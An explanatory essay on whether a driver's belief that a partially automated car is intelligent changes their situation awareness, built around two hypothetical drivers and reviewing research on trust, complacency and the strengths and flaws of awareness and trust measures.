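# How intelligent an automated system seems, and what its user notices

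## Why a belief about intelligence could change what a driver notices

Perceived intelligence is how intelligent a user thinks a system is, regardless of what the system can do. People form such opinions about satellite navigation, autopilots and chess programs, mostly without meaning to. These opinions matter in practice when the user also has to supervise the system, and much of the research on this kind of supervision concerns cars that do part of the driving.

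Two hypothetical drivers, Karin and Olof, own the same model of car and drive it down the same motorway on the same afternoon. The car steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver has to watch it throughout and correct its mistakes. Karin thinks of it as cruise control with steering added. Olof once saw it slow down for a merging van and concluded that it understands traffic. Ahead, roadworks shift the lane to the left, but the old painted lines still run straight into the cones. The software is equally likely to follow the wrong lines in both cars. The drivers may differ in whether they have seen the cones, realised that the car could follow the old lines, and moved a foot near the brake.

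In most of the experiments relevant to such a case, researchers asked drivers how much they trusted the car, told them what to expect of it, or made it seem more human. They did not ask how intelligent drivers thought it was. Trust, expectations and human likeness are closely related to perceived intelligence, but one can change without another changing.

### Awareness of the road and awareness of the car

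Karin and Olof may differ in what human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call situation awareness. The standard account comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who gave the term its first formal definition in 1988 and later divided it into three levels. At level 1, perception, the driver sees the cones and the van in the left-hand mirror. At level 2, comprehension, the driver understands that the cones close the lane and that the van blocks the way out of it. At level 3, projection, the driver foresees that in about five seconds the car will have to brake hard or cut in front of the van. Each level builds on the one below, but reaching one does not guarantee reaching the next. For example, a driver can see a row of cones without understanding what they mean for a car that steers by painted lines.

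Critics of the concept mainly object that it is circular. An investigator infers from an operator's bad reaction that the operator lost awareness, then uses the lost awareness to explain the reaction. This objection has force when nobody measured awareness separately from the reaction, as after most road accidents.

System awareness is the part of situation awareness that concerns the automation's current state, the reasons for its behaviour, and its limits. It has the same three levels. A driver perceives that the steering symbol has turned grey, understands that the car has stopped steering, and foresees that it will drift at the next bend. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, list awareness of the automation's state separately from awareness of the wider system's state. They give the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible failure of awareness of the automation's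 state. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots who know the terrain well can still make that mistake if they lose track of the autopilot's mode.

A driver's belief about how intelligent the car is could increase one kind of awareness and reduce the other. For example, Olof might watch the traffic more than Karin does but check the car's display less.

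### Clever, capable, trusted, relied upon

*Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, borrows a sequence from social psychology that helps to distinguish perceived intelligence, trust and reliance. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived intelligence is a belief, so it belongs at the start of the sequence. Trust comes next, and Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as Olof leaving the steering to the car.

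Any of these links can fail. Olof could think the car is brilliant and still distrust it because he suspects its maker tuned it for speed and comfort. Karin could trust it very little but rely on it anyway at the end of a long shift. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. So a driver's reliance is weak evidence of trust, and even weaker evidence of how intelligent the driver thinks the car is.

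Calibration is the match between the user's trust and the system's actual capability, which is outside the sequence. Over-trust exceeds what the system can do in the situation at hand, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability; a driver with poor resolution trusts the car about as much in a snowstorm as on a dry, empty road. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Olof's conclusion from the merging van has low specificity because he saw one function do well and credited the entire car.

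Olof's mistake also explains how a system can seem intelligent without being reliable. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and note that people infer one from another. Olof saw the car perform gracefully, inferred that a sound process lay behind it, and now expects good performance in roadworks, where he has never seen it drive. The inference would be reasonable with a human driver, because courtesy towards a van and caution near cones tend to come from the same understanding of the road, but software can handle the van well and still fail at the cones. A single clever manoeuvre is also enough to make a system seem intelligent, whereas its reliability can be judged only by counting failures over a long period, and one driver rarely sees enough of them. A system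 can also be reliable without seeming intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is clever, yet most thermostats work for years.

Anthropomorphism, which means crediting a thing with human traits such as intentions, feelings or a personality, is distinct from perceiving it as intelligent. Lee and See describe research in which people responded to software much as they would to a colleague. Dominant users tended to like a program that phrased its advice as an order, and submissive users one that phrased it as a suggestion, although the phrasing did not improve the advice. A human manner may therefore raise perceived intelligence without any change in capability. But it doesn't have to, since a talking doll can seem a little human without seeming clever, and a chess program can seem clever while hardly seeming human. An experimenter who gives a car a name and a voice changes its human-likeness,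 but still has to ask participants whether they also think it more intelligent.

### Who has to watch

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. Karin and Olof both drive Level 2 cars. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives without supervision within set limits, such as slow motorway traffic in dry weather, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A takeover is the driver's return to manual control, either at the car's request or on the driver's own initiative. From Level 4 upwards, the car does not need a takeover to stay safe.

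The scale divides duties between driver and car; it does not rank cars by intelligence. A Level 2 car that handles city junctions may well impress its owner more than a Level 3 car that works only in traffic jams, but the Level 2 driver has to watch the road, while the Level 3 driver may read. Olof's high opinion of his car does not entitle him to look away. At Level 3, a driver is allowed to look away and so can lose track of the road without breaking any rule. What matters then is how much of the situation the driver can take in during the seconds after a request to take over.

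### Out of the loop

The worry that automation makes its supervisors less attentive predates self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly and to step in when it is not. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also monitor automation poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make them keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

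Stepping in is also difficult because the operator needs knowledge that takes time to build up. This knowledge consists more of predictions and decisions about the process than of raw readings. Bainbridge pointed to manual operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once acts on minimal information, and a driver in a takeover has only seconds to build up this knowledge.

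Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and on plant practice and reported no experiment of her own. She argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no proper basis for choosing which of its decisions to accept. Olof is close to that position. If he believes the car reads traffic better than he does, an odd movement of the steering wheel seems to him to have a reason. His belief would then change his comprehension of the scene, even if he looked exactly where Karin looks.

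*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment. The problem is that people who work with automation have trouble taking over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less because they are watching a decision rather than making it.

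That mechanism does not depend on any belief about intelligence. Someone who thought the expert system was stupid but let it run anyway could lose track of what was happening just as badly. So comparing automated with manual driving cannot show the effect of perceived intelligence. To show that, a study has to compare people who use the same automation but hold different beliefs about its intelligence, as Karin and Olof do.

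Researchers on driving have also used the phrase "out of the loop" loosely. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, traced it to a 1972 patent for aircraft control and found that some writers apply it as soon as the driver's hands leave the wheel, and others only when the driver stops monitoring the road. Their definition covers both physical control and monitoring. A driver like Karin, who has given up the steering but still watches the road, is in an intermediate state they call "on the loop". They also cautioned that the common claim that more automation makes drivers worse at stepping in still lacked concrete evidence.

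Complacency is narrower. It means that users check the automation too little because they assume it works. The evidence that this belief leads to poor monitoring is less clear than the term suggests. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a complacency scale, a questionnaire on the general tendency to trust automation. People with high scores caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while people with low scores caught 18.7%. These figures come from a single condition, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. The questionnaire did not measure opinions of a particular system, but the result still makes it hard to assume that people who think well of automation will monitor it badly.

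A related term is automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies to users who defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available to them. Olof would show automation bias if he saw the cones and still let the car continue, whereas if he were complacent, he would not have seen them.

### Two predictions

One possibility, the complacency prediction, is that Olof's high opinion of the car makes him less aware. He would expect few failures, so he would check less and therefore know less about the road and the car. When the car followed the old lines, he would take over late or not at all.

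The other answer, the spare-attention prediction, starts from the same belief. Because Olof thinks the car is clever, he hands over part of the task, while Karin keeps steering in her head and doubting each correction. That part no longer takes up Olof's attention, and some of the attention he saves goes to the surroundings. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) gives this idea some support from a simulated control task. When the computer took over choosing between options, participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness. The same experiment also supports the opposing side, since participants were worse at recovering from a failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. It varied what the computer did, not how clever participants thought it was. Thill, Hemeren and Nilsson (2014) did ask drivers about intelligence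 in *The apparent intelligence of a system as a factor in situation awareness*, and those who rated the car highly spent more time glancing at the surroundings.

Under both predictions, Olof may check the car less often than Karin does. The predictions conflict mainly over how much attention he pays to the surroundings. They also don't specify where the saved attention goes, which could be to the mirrors or to a telephone. A glance at the fields through the side window counts as looking at the surroundings but doesn't help a driver notice cones in the lane ahead.

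### When is a look worth it?

A simple rule makes the complacency prediction exact. Let *p* be the driver's believed probability that the system will fail in the next stretch of road, *C* the cost of missing that failure, and *c* the cost of a look, in effort or in whatever the look interrupts. The driver looks when

*p* × *C* > *c*

Bainbridge made the same argument when she wrote that an operator will not watch a screen if the computer control is very unlikely to fail. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that missing a failure is 10,000 times as bad as the effort of looking. Looking is then worthwhile if the driver believes the probability of failure is above 1 in 10,000. Karin believes that the car fails in one out of every 2,000 ten-second stretches, and Olof believes that it fails in one out of every 40,000, so only Karin has reason to look.

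| Invented example | Karin | Olof |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of failure in ten seconds | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Expected loss from not looking (*p* × *C*) | 5 units | 0.25 units |
| Cost of a look (*c*) | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Does a look pay within the ten seconds? | Yes | No |
| Time until a look pays | 2 seconds | 40 seconds |

The last row is based on the assumption that the believed risk builds up evenly between looks. Karin reaches the threshold of 1 in 10,000 after two seconds and Olof after forty. At 110 kilometres an hour, she covers about 60 metres between looks and he covers 1.2 kilometres.

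Exactly how much more often one driver should look than the other depends on how a missed failure does harm. If the harm grows with every second the failure goes unnoticed, the best frequency of looking is proportional to the square root of the believed failure rate. The twentyfold difference in belief then leads to only about a 4.5-fold difference in looking, though the driver who expects more failures should still look more often.

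Nothing so far shows which of the two drivers is right. Suppose the car actually fails once in 5,000 stretches. It is then worth looking every five seconds, so Karin looks more than she needs to and Olof over-trusts the car. He is unlikely to find this out soon. The car would fail about once in fourteen hours of driving, so if he commutes an hour a day, he would wait an average of about fourteen working days for a failure, growing surer of the car as he waited.

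Suppose instead that the car fails only once in 40,000 stretches on the open motorway, so Olof's high opinion of it is correct. When he reaches roadworks, the car starts failing once in 500 stretches. The expected loss from not looking rises to 20 units per stretch, and it is worth looking every half second, which amounts to watching all the time. Olof's opinion was well calibrated a kilometre earlier, but he has not changed it, so he now over-trusts the car. On these numbers, he may not look again until he is already in the roadworks. The danger comes less from his high rating of the car than from his applying the same rating to every road.

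The rule describes when a driver might find looking worthwhile, but at Level 2 both drivers are legally required to watch throughout. It also assumes that drivers can freely choose when to look, which Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance contradicts. And the believed failure rate is only one of the rule's three quantities. If Karin picks up her telephone and the cost of a look rises from 1 unit to 6, she looks every twelve seconds instead of every two, even though her opinion of the car is still low. An observer who counted only her glances might wrongly conclude that she thinks highly of the system.

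The spare-attention prediction also depends on the cost of a look, *c*. If handing over the steering makes it easier for Olof to look around, his *c* falls along with his *p*. To look as often as Karin does, he would need a *c* of 0.05 units, a twentieth of hers. A saving in effort is unlikely to lower it that much. The prediction is more plausible where drivers look around for reasons other than catching the car's mistakes, such as finding the right turning.

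## How awareness and perceived intelligence are measured

To compare Karin with Olof, a researcher needs to know how aware each driver is of the road and the car, and how intelligent each thinks the car is. Researchers infer awareness from answers to questions, self-ratings, eye movements or driving. They measure perceived intelligence almost entirely by asking people. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, lists 38 tools for measuring awareness. Researchers had used 26 of them with healthcare staff and only six with drivers.

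### Stopping the drive to ask questions

The best-known tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for aviation. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what was happening at that moment. The simulator records the true state, so the experimenter can mark each answer right or wrong. The simulation then resumes until the next freeze. The score is the percentage of correct answers, usually calculated separately for perception, comprehension and projection.

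Motz, Dalinger and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT*, used the method with 26 experienced mariners on a simulated ship's bridge. Each mariner sailed four scenarios of 21.5 to 25 minutes, with four freezes in each and four questions at each freeze. The questions covered perception (such as the ship's current position), comprehension (such as the distance to the next waypoint) and projection (such as the number of minutes to the pilot station). The team had started with about 70 questions and cut them to 16 after trying them out. In fog, the mariners answered more questions correctly on a bridge that combined radar, chart and traffic information than on a traditional one. In clear weather, they did about equally well on both.

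The mariners also did better on perception than on the two higher levels, which Motz and colleagues took as evidence that the method was valid. This evidence is weak, because the same pattern would appear if the perception questions were easier. Sorting questions into levels also takes judgement. For example, the distance to a waypoint counts as comprehension if the mariner has to work it out, but hardly does if a display shows it.

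Suppose Olof is driving in a simulator, and the experimenter stops it about five seconds before the roadworks. The questions and answers below are invented.

| Level | Question | True state | Olof's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast are you going? | 110 km/h | 110 km/h | Yes |
| 1 | What is standing on the road ahead? | Cones | Cones | Yes |
| 1 | What is in the left-hand mirror? | A van | Nothing | No |
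| 2 | Is the gap to the car in front shrinking? | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | What do the cones close off? | His lane | The hard shoulder | No |
| 2 | Which lines is your car following? | The old ones | The new ones | No |
| 3 | Where will your car be in five seconds if nobody steers? | Among the cones | In the shifted lane | No |
| 3 | Where will the van be in five seconds? | Beside him | Doesn't know | No |
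| 3 | Will someone have to brake or steer within five seconds? | Yes | No | No |

Olof scores 67% for perception, 33% for comprehension and 0% for projection. His overall score of 33% would not show that he saw the cones but misread them. The question about the lines is the only one about system awareness. Without it, the questions would have tested only his knowledge of the road. With three questions per level, one lucky guess raises a level's score by 33 percentage points, so researchers need several freezes and many drivers.

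The most common objection to SAGAT is that stopping the task changes it. A driver who has just answered a question about the mirror may check the mirror more often for the rest of the drive. Endsley replies that the questions vary and the freezes come at unpredictable times, so people cannot prepare. She also reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) that freezes did not noticeably affect fighter pilots' performance in a simulator.

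Critics also object that SAGAT tests memory. A driver who can look at the speedometer at any time has little reason to remember the speed, and may act on things that are hard to put into words afterwards. Endsley answered that people store the important parts of a situation in a mental model that outlasts the freeze, and the pilots in her 1995 work could still report on the situation five or six minutes after the simulation stopped. Her answer is more convincing for the van, which a driver needs to keep in mind, than for a number on a display. SAGAT also cannot be used on a real motorway, because the traffic cannot be frozen.

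### Asking while the car keeps moving

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed with air traffic controllers in the 1990s, lets an experimenter question operators without freezing the task or blanking the screens. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, asks it once the operator accepts, and times the answer. The delay before accepting serves as a measure of workload, and the time to a correct answer as a measure of awareness.

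Under SPAM, people get credit for knowing where to look. If the experimenter asks what is in the left-hand mirror, Karin might answer from memory in one second, while Olof glances at the mirror and answers in two and a half. Olof's answer would count as correct but slow, whereas he would be wrong under SAGAT. That seems fair for information that is always within reach, but less fair for a hazard, because a driver who would find a van only if asked about it doesn't know it is there.

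Asking the question can also create the awareness it is supposed to measure. Once Olof has looked in the mirror to answer, he knows about the van and may drive differently. Answering while driving also takes attention, so a driver who answers slowly may know the traffic well but be busy with it. The separate delay before accepting the question is meant to show when a driver is busy, but it covers only the moment before the question, not the effort of answering.

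### Asking drivers to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor published in 1990, needs neither a simulator nor a record of the true state. After the task, people rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three concern the demand on attention (*D*), four the supply of attention (*S*) and three the understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is

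SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

Suppose the experimenter ends the simulated drive at the freeze and gives both drivers the form before either learns what the car would have done.

| Part of SART | Aspects rated | Possible sum | Olof | Karin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Instability, complexity, variability | 3 to 21 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 |
| Supply | Alertness, concentration, division of attention, spare capacity | 4 to 28 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 21 | 6 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 18 |
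| Understanding | Amount of information, its quality, familiarity | 3 to 21 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Score | *U* − (*D* − *S*) | −14 to 46 | 33 | 19 |

Olof's score is 18 − (6 − 21) = 33, and Karin's is 15 − (14 − 18) = 19. Yet Karin had noticed the van, understood the cones and got eight of the nine SAGAT questions right, while Olof got three. Olof can't lower his rating for things he doesn't know he missed. Demand accounts for 8 of the 14 points between them, because the road seemed calm to Olof, who had not understood it.

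This is a serious problem for research on perceived intelligence. A driver who thinks the car is clever is likely to find the drive less demanding, and because the SART formula subtracts demand, the driver's awareness score rises. The higher score could appear to support the spare-attention prediction even if the driver noticed nothing more. Researchers who use SART here should at least report its three parts separately.

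Self-ratings also depend on the outcome. *Measuring Situation Awareness* includes evidence that people who succeed at a task may rate their awareness too high, and people who fail may rate it too low. If the drive had continued and the car had hit the cones, Olof would probably have rated his awareness lower, even though he would have known just as much beforehand.

The ranges in the table apply only when researchers add up the ten ratings. Some researchers average the ratings within each part instead, so the score runs from −5 to 13. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with thirty drivers that used averages. Each driver made three trips in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed but could not steer around stopped vehicles. On one trip the car gave no messages.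 On another a voice announced a stopped vehicle ahead, and on the third it also told drivers whether they needed to take control. The published SART scores were 7.9, 8.2 and 8.9 respectively, and only the last was significantly higher than the others.

However, those scores don't match the formula. Applying it to the component averages in the same table gives 5.1, 5.9 and 4.7, which would rank the trip with the fullest messages last. A misprint may explain part of the discrepancy, since the supply of attention on that trip falls to 2.2 in the table but rises in the text. It can't explain the other two scores. The rise in the understanding ratings, from 4.3 without messages to 4.7 with the fullest ones, is more reliable evidence than the overall score.

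### Following the eyes

An eye tracker records where a driver looks without interrupting the drive. The simplest measure is glance share, the proportion of time the driver spends looking at a given area, such as the road, a mirror or the display. Many researchers call the glance share for the road the "monitoring ratio". They also record how long each glance lasts and how often the eyes move between areas.

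Drivers with the same monitoring ratio, the share of time spent looking at the road, can differ greatly in how long they look away at a time. Suppose two drivers each look away for 12 seconds in a minute, so both have a ratio of 80%. One looks away twelve times for one second each, and the other twice for six seconds each. At 110 kilometres an hour, the first travels about 31 metres during each look away and the second about 183 metres. The second driver could miss the start of roadworks.

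In the experiment by Petersen and colleagues, drivers also searched for letters on a touchscreen and could win money for doing it well. They looked at the road for 18% of the time when the car gave no messages, 12% when it announced stopped vehicles and 12.5% when it also told them what to do. On average, they switched their gaze between road and touchscreen 0.44 times a second without messages and 0.36 times with them, but this difference was not statistically significant. If these rates count switches in both directions, an average look at the road lasted about 0.8 seconds without messages and 0.7 seconds with them.

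The drivers watched the road less but rated their understanding the same or higher, probably because the voice told them what they would otherwise have had to look for. People can monitor the road less without becoming less aware of it if another source supplies the information. But nobody stopped these drivers to ask what was on the road, and there was no other moving traffic to notice, so it is unclear whether they knew more or only felt that they did.

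Gaze share also does not reflect what was worth looking at. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2019) proposed scoring eye movements against events. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The eye-movement score was the percentage of crossings during which the person glanced at the relevant dial. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and participants wrote down the state of the dials, much as in SAGAT.

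People with higher eye-movement scores detected more crossings, with a correlation of 0.78 between individuals. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) For single crossings the correlation was only 0.31, and the answers given during the blank screens were weakly related to performance. The result favours eye movements, but the task suited them, because someone who has to spot a pointer crossing a line must look at that dial and then has little left to understand. On a motorway, by contrast, a researcher would first have to decide which objects matter at each moment, and a driver can predict a van's path without looking at it again.

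Eye trackers mostly capture the perception level. They record that Olof looked at the cones, but not that he thought they marked a closed hard shoulder. Some drivers in later experiments looked straight at a hazard and still crashed into it.

### Watching the driver take over

Behaviour at takeover is closer to what people ultimately care about, whether the driver prevents a crash. Researchers time how long the driver takes to first move the wheel or pedals after a takeover request or a hazard. They also record how hard the driver brakes, how close the car comes to an obstacle, and whether it crashes.

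How quickly drivers take over from an automated system is a poor measure of their awareness. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, cites experiments in which drivers took over in as little as one second, and argues that this is too short to rebuild awareness. Drivers can grab the wheel by reflex before they know what is around them.

Lu tested how long people take to become aware of the traffic around them by showing 34 people traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a top-down view of the scene on a screen and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. This method resembles SAGAT, but it has no question wording that could hint at which car matters. People judged the number of cars better after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

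In a second experiment, 32 people also had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Some clips showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill. Even after watching for nine seconds, participants chose correctly in only 75% of these dangerous scenes. In the one-second clips, they looked at the hazard instead of checking the rear-view mirror, and they rebuilt the scene less accurately. On a real road, such a driver might brake promptly for the stopped car without knowing there was a lorry behind. Lu's participants watched clips on a monitor and had no car to control, so the times roughly indicate how quickly people take in a scene but not how quickly they take over the driving.

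A slow takeover is just as ambiguous. Petersen and colleagues treated waiting longer as a sign of trust. After a stopped car appeared, their drivers took control in an average of 9.1 seconds when there were no messages, 8.0 seconds when the voice announced the car, and 9.9 seconds when the voice also told them to take control. That instruction came about 9 seconds after the car appeared, so drivers may have waited because they expected to be told when to act, which would show trust in the warning more than in the automated driving. On the road, a driver who had not seen the obstacle would also wait.

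### What happened when researchers compared the measures

*The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*, a meta-analysis by Endsley (2020), pools the results of many studies to examine whether people who score well on SAGAT also tend to score well on SART. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, some of these studies found moderate correlations between SART and question-based methods, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley concluded that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload more than their awareness. Olof's invented scores are an extreme example of the common mismatch between the two kinds of measure.

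Some of the studies also found that SART scores rose with workload, even though the formula subtracts demand. This may be because people in a demanding task also report being more alert and concentrating harder, which adds to the supply of attention. But actual awareness can fall as workload rises. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found a drop of about 20% among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task.

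A second meta-analysis, Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021), compared SAGAT with SPAM. Endsley judged SAGAT more sensitive, meaning that it more often detected differences between displays, training or other conditions. She rejected the criticisms that SAGAT disrupts the task and relies too heavily on memory, and saw more signs of disruption with SPAM. Both methods seemed to predict performance well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM.

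*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) argues that Endsley's average correlations between awareness and performance are too high because she included only correlations that were positive and statistically significant or nearly so. She reasoned that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. Bakdash and colleagues replied that she had used the results themselves to decide what was relevant, which made it almost impossible for the evidence to contradict her.

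The effect of such a filter depends on sample size. The typical study had 24 participants, so a correlation below about 0.27 would not pass even the looser threshold. The average of the results that do pass must therefore be above about 0.27, whatever the true relation is. Endsley also gave a paper the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its results was significant. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of being significant, but a paper with three independent tests has a 79% chance of at least one significant result.

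Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations in them. The average correlation between awareness and performance fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which means awareness accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance (the correlation squared) rather than about 21%. Results varied so widely that a new one could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66. The true average may be lower still, since 14 of the papers mentioned 139 further results without giving full figures, mostly because they were not significant. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 results from 87 studies and again found a moderate positive relation with performance.

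The same criticism weakens Endsley's defence of freezing. Bakdash and colleagues pointed out that she had counted studies that found no significant disruption as showing no disruption. In an experiment with 24 people, a freeze could do some harm without the effect reaching significance. The critique doesn't show that SAGAT is a bad method, though, because it concerns how much awareness predicts, not whether the questions measure awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still names SAGAT as the best current choice because it has the most evidence of validity, while noting that it is awkward to use.

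A correlation of 0.29 between awareness and performance is too weak for either to serve as a measure of the other when comparing Karin with Olof. Olof's high opinion of the car could lower his SAGAT score without making him crash more often, and he could take over safely having understood little of what was going on.

### Rating a machine's intelligence

The most widely used scale for perceived intelligence comes from research on robots. Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009), in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety of Robots*, put together five short questionnaires known as the Godspeed scales. For perceived intelligence, people rate the robot on a five-point scale between each of five pairs of words: incompetent and competent, ignorant and knowledgeable, irresponsible and responsible, unintelligent and intelligent,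 foolish and sensible. The score is the average of the five ratings.

Karin might rate her car 4 for competent, 2 for knowledgeable, 3 for responsible, 2 for intelligent and 3 for sensible, which averages 2.8. Olof might give 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, an average of 4.4. They agree that the car is competent but disagree about whether it understands anything. The averages obscure this disagreement, which is the interesting part for a study of over-trust. "Competent" and "responsible" are also close to what trust questionnaires ask about, so a correlation between a Godspeed score and trust may arise partly because people answer nearly the same question twice.

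Some researchers ask for a single rating instead, such as how intelligent the car seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. This is quick enough to repeat during a drive and doesn't combine "intelligent" with other words. But a single answer is sensitive to mood and wording, and each driver chooses the standard of comparison. Karin might give her car a 5 because it is clever for a cruise control, while Olof might give his a 5 because it drives nearly as well as his brother. With either method, a rating of the whole car also doesn't capture specificity, so it can't distinguish a driver who admires the car only on open motorways from one who expects the same skill in roadworks.

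Interviews can bring out such differences. If an interviewer asks Olof why the car slowed down for the van, he might say that it "knew" the van wanted to merge. A researcher can learn more about what Olof probably expects at the cones from that answer than from a rating of 5 on a form. Interview answers also take much longer to collect, and two researchers may classify the same answer differently. People use words like "knew" loosely about computers they don't consider intelligent, so an interviewer has to ask what the driver expects the car to do next.

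With all these methods, it matters when the driver rates the car. A rating before the drive reflects the driver's existing expectations, while a rating afterwards also reflects what the car did and what the driver noticed. If Olof had not seen the car nearly follow the wrong lines, he would still call it intelligent after the drive.

### Rating trust

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) built the scale that many later researchers have used to measure trust, and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They had people rate how closely a large set of words related to trust or distrust, then had them compare pairs of words, and grouped the words by similarity. They used the groups to write twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the user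 is wary of it, and the other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable.

To get one score, researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all twelve ratings. A driver who gives 2 to each of the five distrust statements and 5 to each of the seven trust statements scores (5 × 6 + 7 × 5) ÷ 12, or about 5.4. This score alone can't show over-trust, because the scale doesn't measure what the car can do.

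The trust statements mix trust itself with beliefs about performance, such as whether the system is reliable. Words like "deceptive" also suit a person better than a lane-keeping system. Drivers may rate them low because they seem out of place, which would raise the trust score of nearly every car.

Questionnaires can also miss differences in what people do. Petersen and colleagues measured trust with a different questionnaire, adapted from work by Muir and Moray. Reported trust was about the same whether the voice only announced a stopped vehicle (30.6) or also gave an instruction (31.3). Yet drivers who heard the instruction waited almost two seconds longer to take control and came 45 metres closer to the stopped car before changing lanes.

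### Beliefs that researchers record and beliefs that they change

In the simplest design, researchers let drivers form their own opinion of a car's intelligence, record it, and check whether it correlates with awareness. This can establish that the two are related among ordinary drivers. Even with perfect scales, it would not show that the belief changes awareness, because the relation may have other causes.

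In a hypothetical study, 20 experienced drivers each notice 8 out of 10 hazards, and 20 novices each notice 5. Fifteen of the experienced drivers and 5 of the novices think the car is intelligent, perhaps because experienced drivers know how hard driving is. Opinion has no effect on noticing, yet the 20 drivers who think the car is intelligent notice 7.25 hazards on average, and the other 20 notice 5.75. A researcher who ignored experience would conclude that thinking highly of the car helps drivers notice hazards.

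Looking around can also affect a driver's opinion of the car. A driver who spends the trip looking at the scenery misses the car's small mistakes and then rates it as intelligent. Drivers with a high opinion of the car would then be the ones who looked around more, which matches the spare-attention prediction even though the looking around came first. Recording the opinion before the drive rules out this explanation, but experience or temperament could still affect both the opinion and how much the driver looks around.

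To test whether perceived intelligence affects awareness, researchers have to change how intelligent the car seems to drivers. They randomly assign drivers to two groups, give both groups the same car and road, and lead one group to think the car is more intelligent. Random assignment spreads experience and temperament roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference in awareness larger than chance would explain must come from the treatment.

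The treatment never changes only how intelligent drivers believe the car is. A leaflet that calls the car clever may also make them more relaxed, and one that warns of trouble in roadworks also tells them where to look. Researchers therefore need a manipulation check, in which they ask both groups how intelligent the car seemed and confirm that the answers differ. Ideally they also ask about trust and human likeness, to see what else changed.

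A weak treatment can hide a real effect. Suppose that believing the car is clever lowers a driver's SAGAT score by 10 percentage points, and that the leaflet convinces two drivers in five who would otherwise have doubted it. The groups would then differ by only 4 points on average, less than half a question on a twelve-question test. An experiment with a few dozen drivers would probably miss that difference, and a report of "no effect" would mean little without the manipulation check.

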